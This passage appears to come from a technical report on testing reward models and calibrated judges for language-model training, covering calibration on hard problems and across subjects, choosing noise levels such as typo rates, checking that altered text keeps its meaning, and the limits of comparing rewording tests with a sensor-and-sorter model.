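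The calibration was less accurate on hard problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Much of this gap may come from a change in the mix of answers, since 36% were right in the calibration data. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, an answer with a 0.5 probability of being right in the calibration data has a probability of only about 0.27 when 17% are right. The pessimistic sorter likewise misjudged the share of good items.

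Calibration also varied by subject. Before calibration, when the decision model gave a probability above 0.9, it was right 87% to 94% of the time in maths, general knowledge and instruction following, but only about 75% of the time in code and graduate-level science. Calibrating on 100 labelled code answers helped with code much more than calibrating on maths answers, which helped only slightly.

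The training results come from one seed, one small policy and one subject. The researchers' own company built the decision model. Testing the same trained policy twice gave accuracies almost a point apart, so it is still unclear which of the two judges works better as a training reward.

### Choosing noise levels for text

Much of the earlier advice on test design also applies to text. The noise level can be the share of words with a typo, the number of rounds of translation, or the share of training labels reversed. For the shift caused by training, the level can be the number of training steps or the N in best-of-N. Wu and colleagues tested each kind of typo at only one rate, 50% of words for swapped letters and 30% for other kinds, so their results don't show where accuracy starts to fall. Testing at 0%, 3%, 10% and 30% would give a curve of accuracy against typo rate. Every reward model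 should get the same altered texts.

The tester also has to check that the altered text keeps its original meaning. For some changes, Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 between numerical summaries of the original and altered texts. This check catches large changes in meaning but could miss a deleted "not". In maths and code, it is safer to check the altered answer against the answer key or run the altered program.

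For matters of taste, people can judge the altered pairs without seeing the originals. Suppose a second group of raters agrees with the original labels on 90% of unaltered pairs and 88% of altered ones. If rewording changed which response was better in a fraction f of pairs, the expected agreement on altered pairs is 0.9(1 − f) + 0.1f, which equals 0.88 when f = 2.5%. If a reward model changes its ranking on 20% of the pairs, altered meaning can't explain most of those changes.

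High scores on the preferred responses in the training data are weak evidence that a reward model will generalize to new inputs, as weak as a high score on the expert's own policy. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original agreeing and disagreeing responses perfectly, but gave opposite rankings of the paraphrases.

### Where the comparison with the sorter fails

A noisier sensor gives the sorter less information, so the best action may change, and the test is whether the re-optimised policy changes with it. A rewording test assumes that the correct ranking stays the same, and nobody trains a new policy. It can show that a reward model is unstable, but not how good a policy trained on that reward would be. If a prompt is so heavily damaged that it becomes unreadable, the correct ranking may change too, because the best response may be to ask what the user meant. The original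 ranking is then as poor a standard as the frozen expert.

Regret is also harder to measure for tasks without an answer key, such as writing an apology or a poem. A tester who has a key can compare a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the key, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did. The closest substitute for open-ended tasks is to collect new human judgements of the trained policy's responses, but those also contain errors.

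The quality of the sorter's item also doesn't depend on the sensor's reading, so we can add noise to the reading and still calculate the reward from the item. A written response has no such separate state, because the reward model's input is the same text it has to score. A typo in a cover letter, for example, is both noise in the input and a real fault in the letter.
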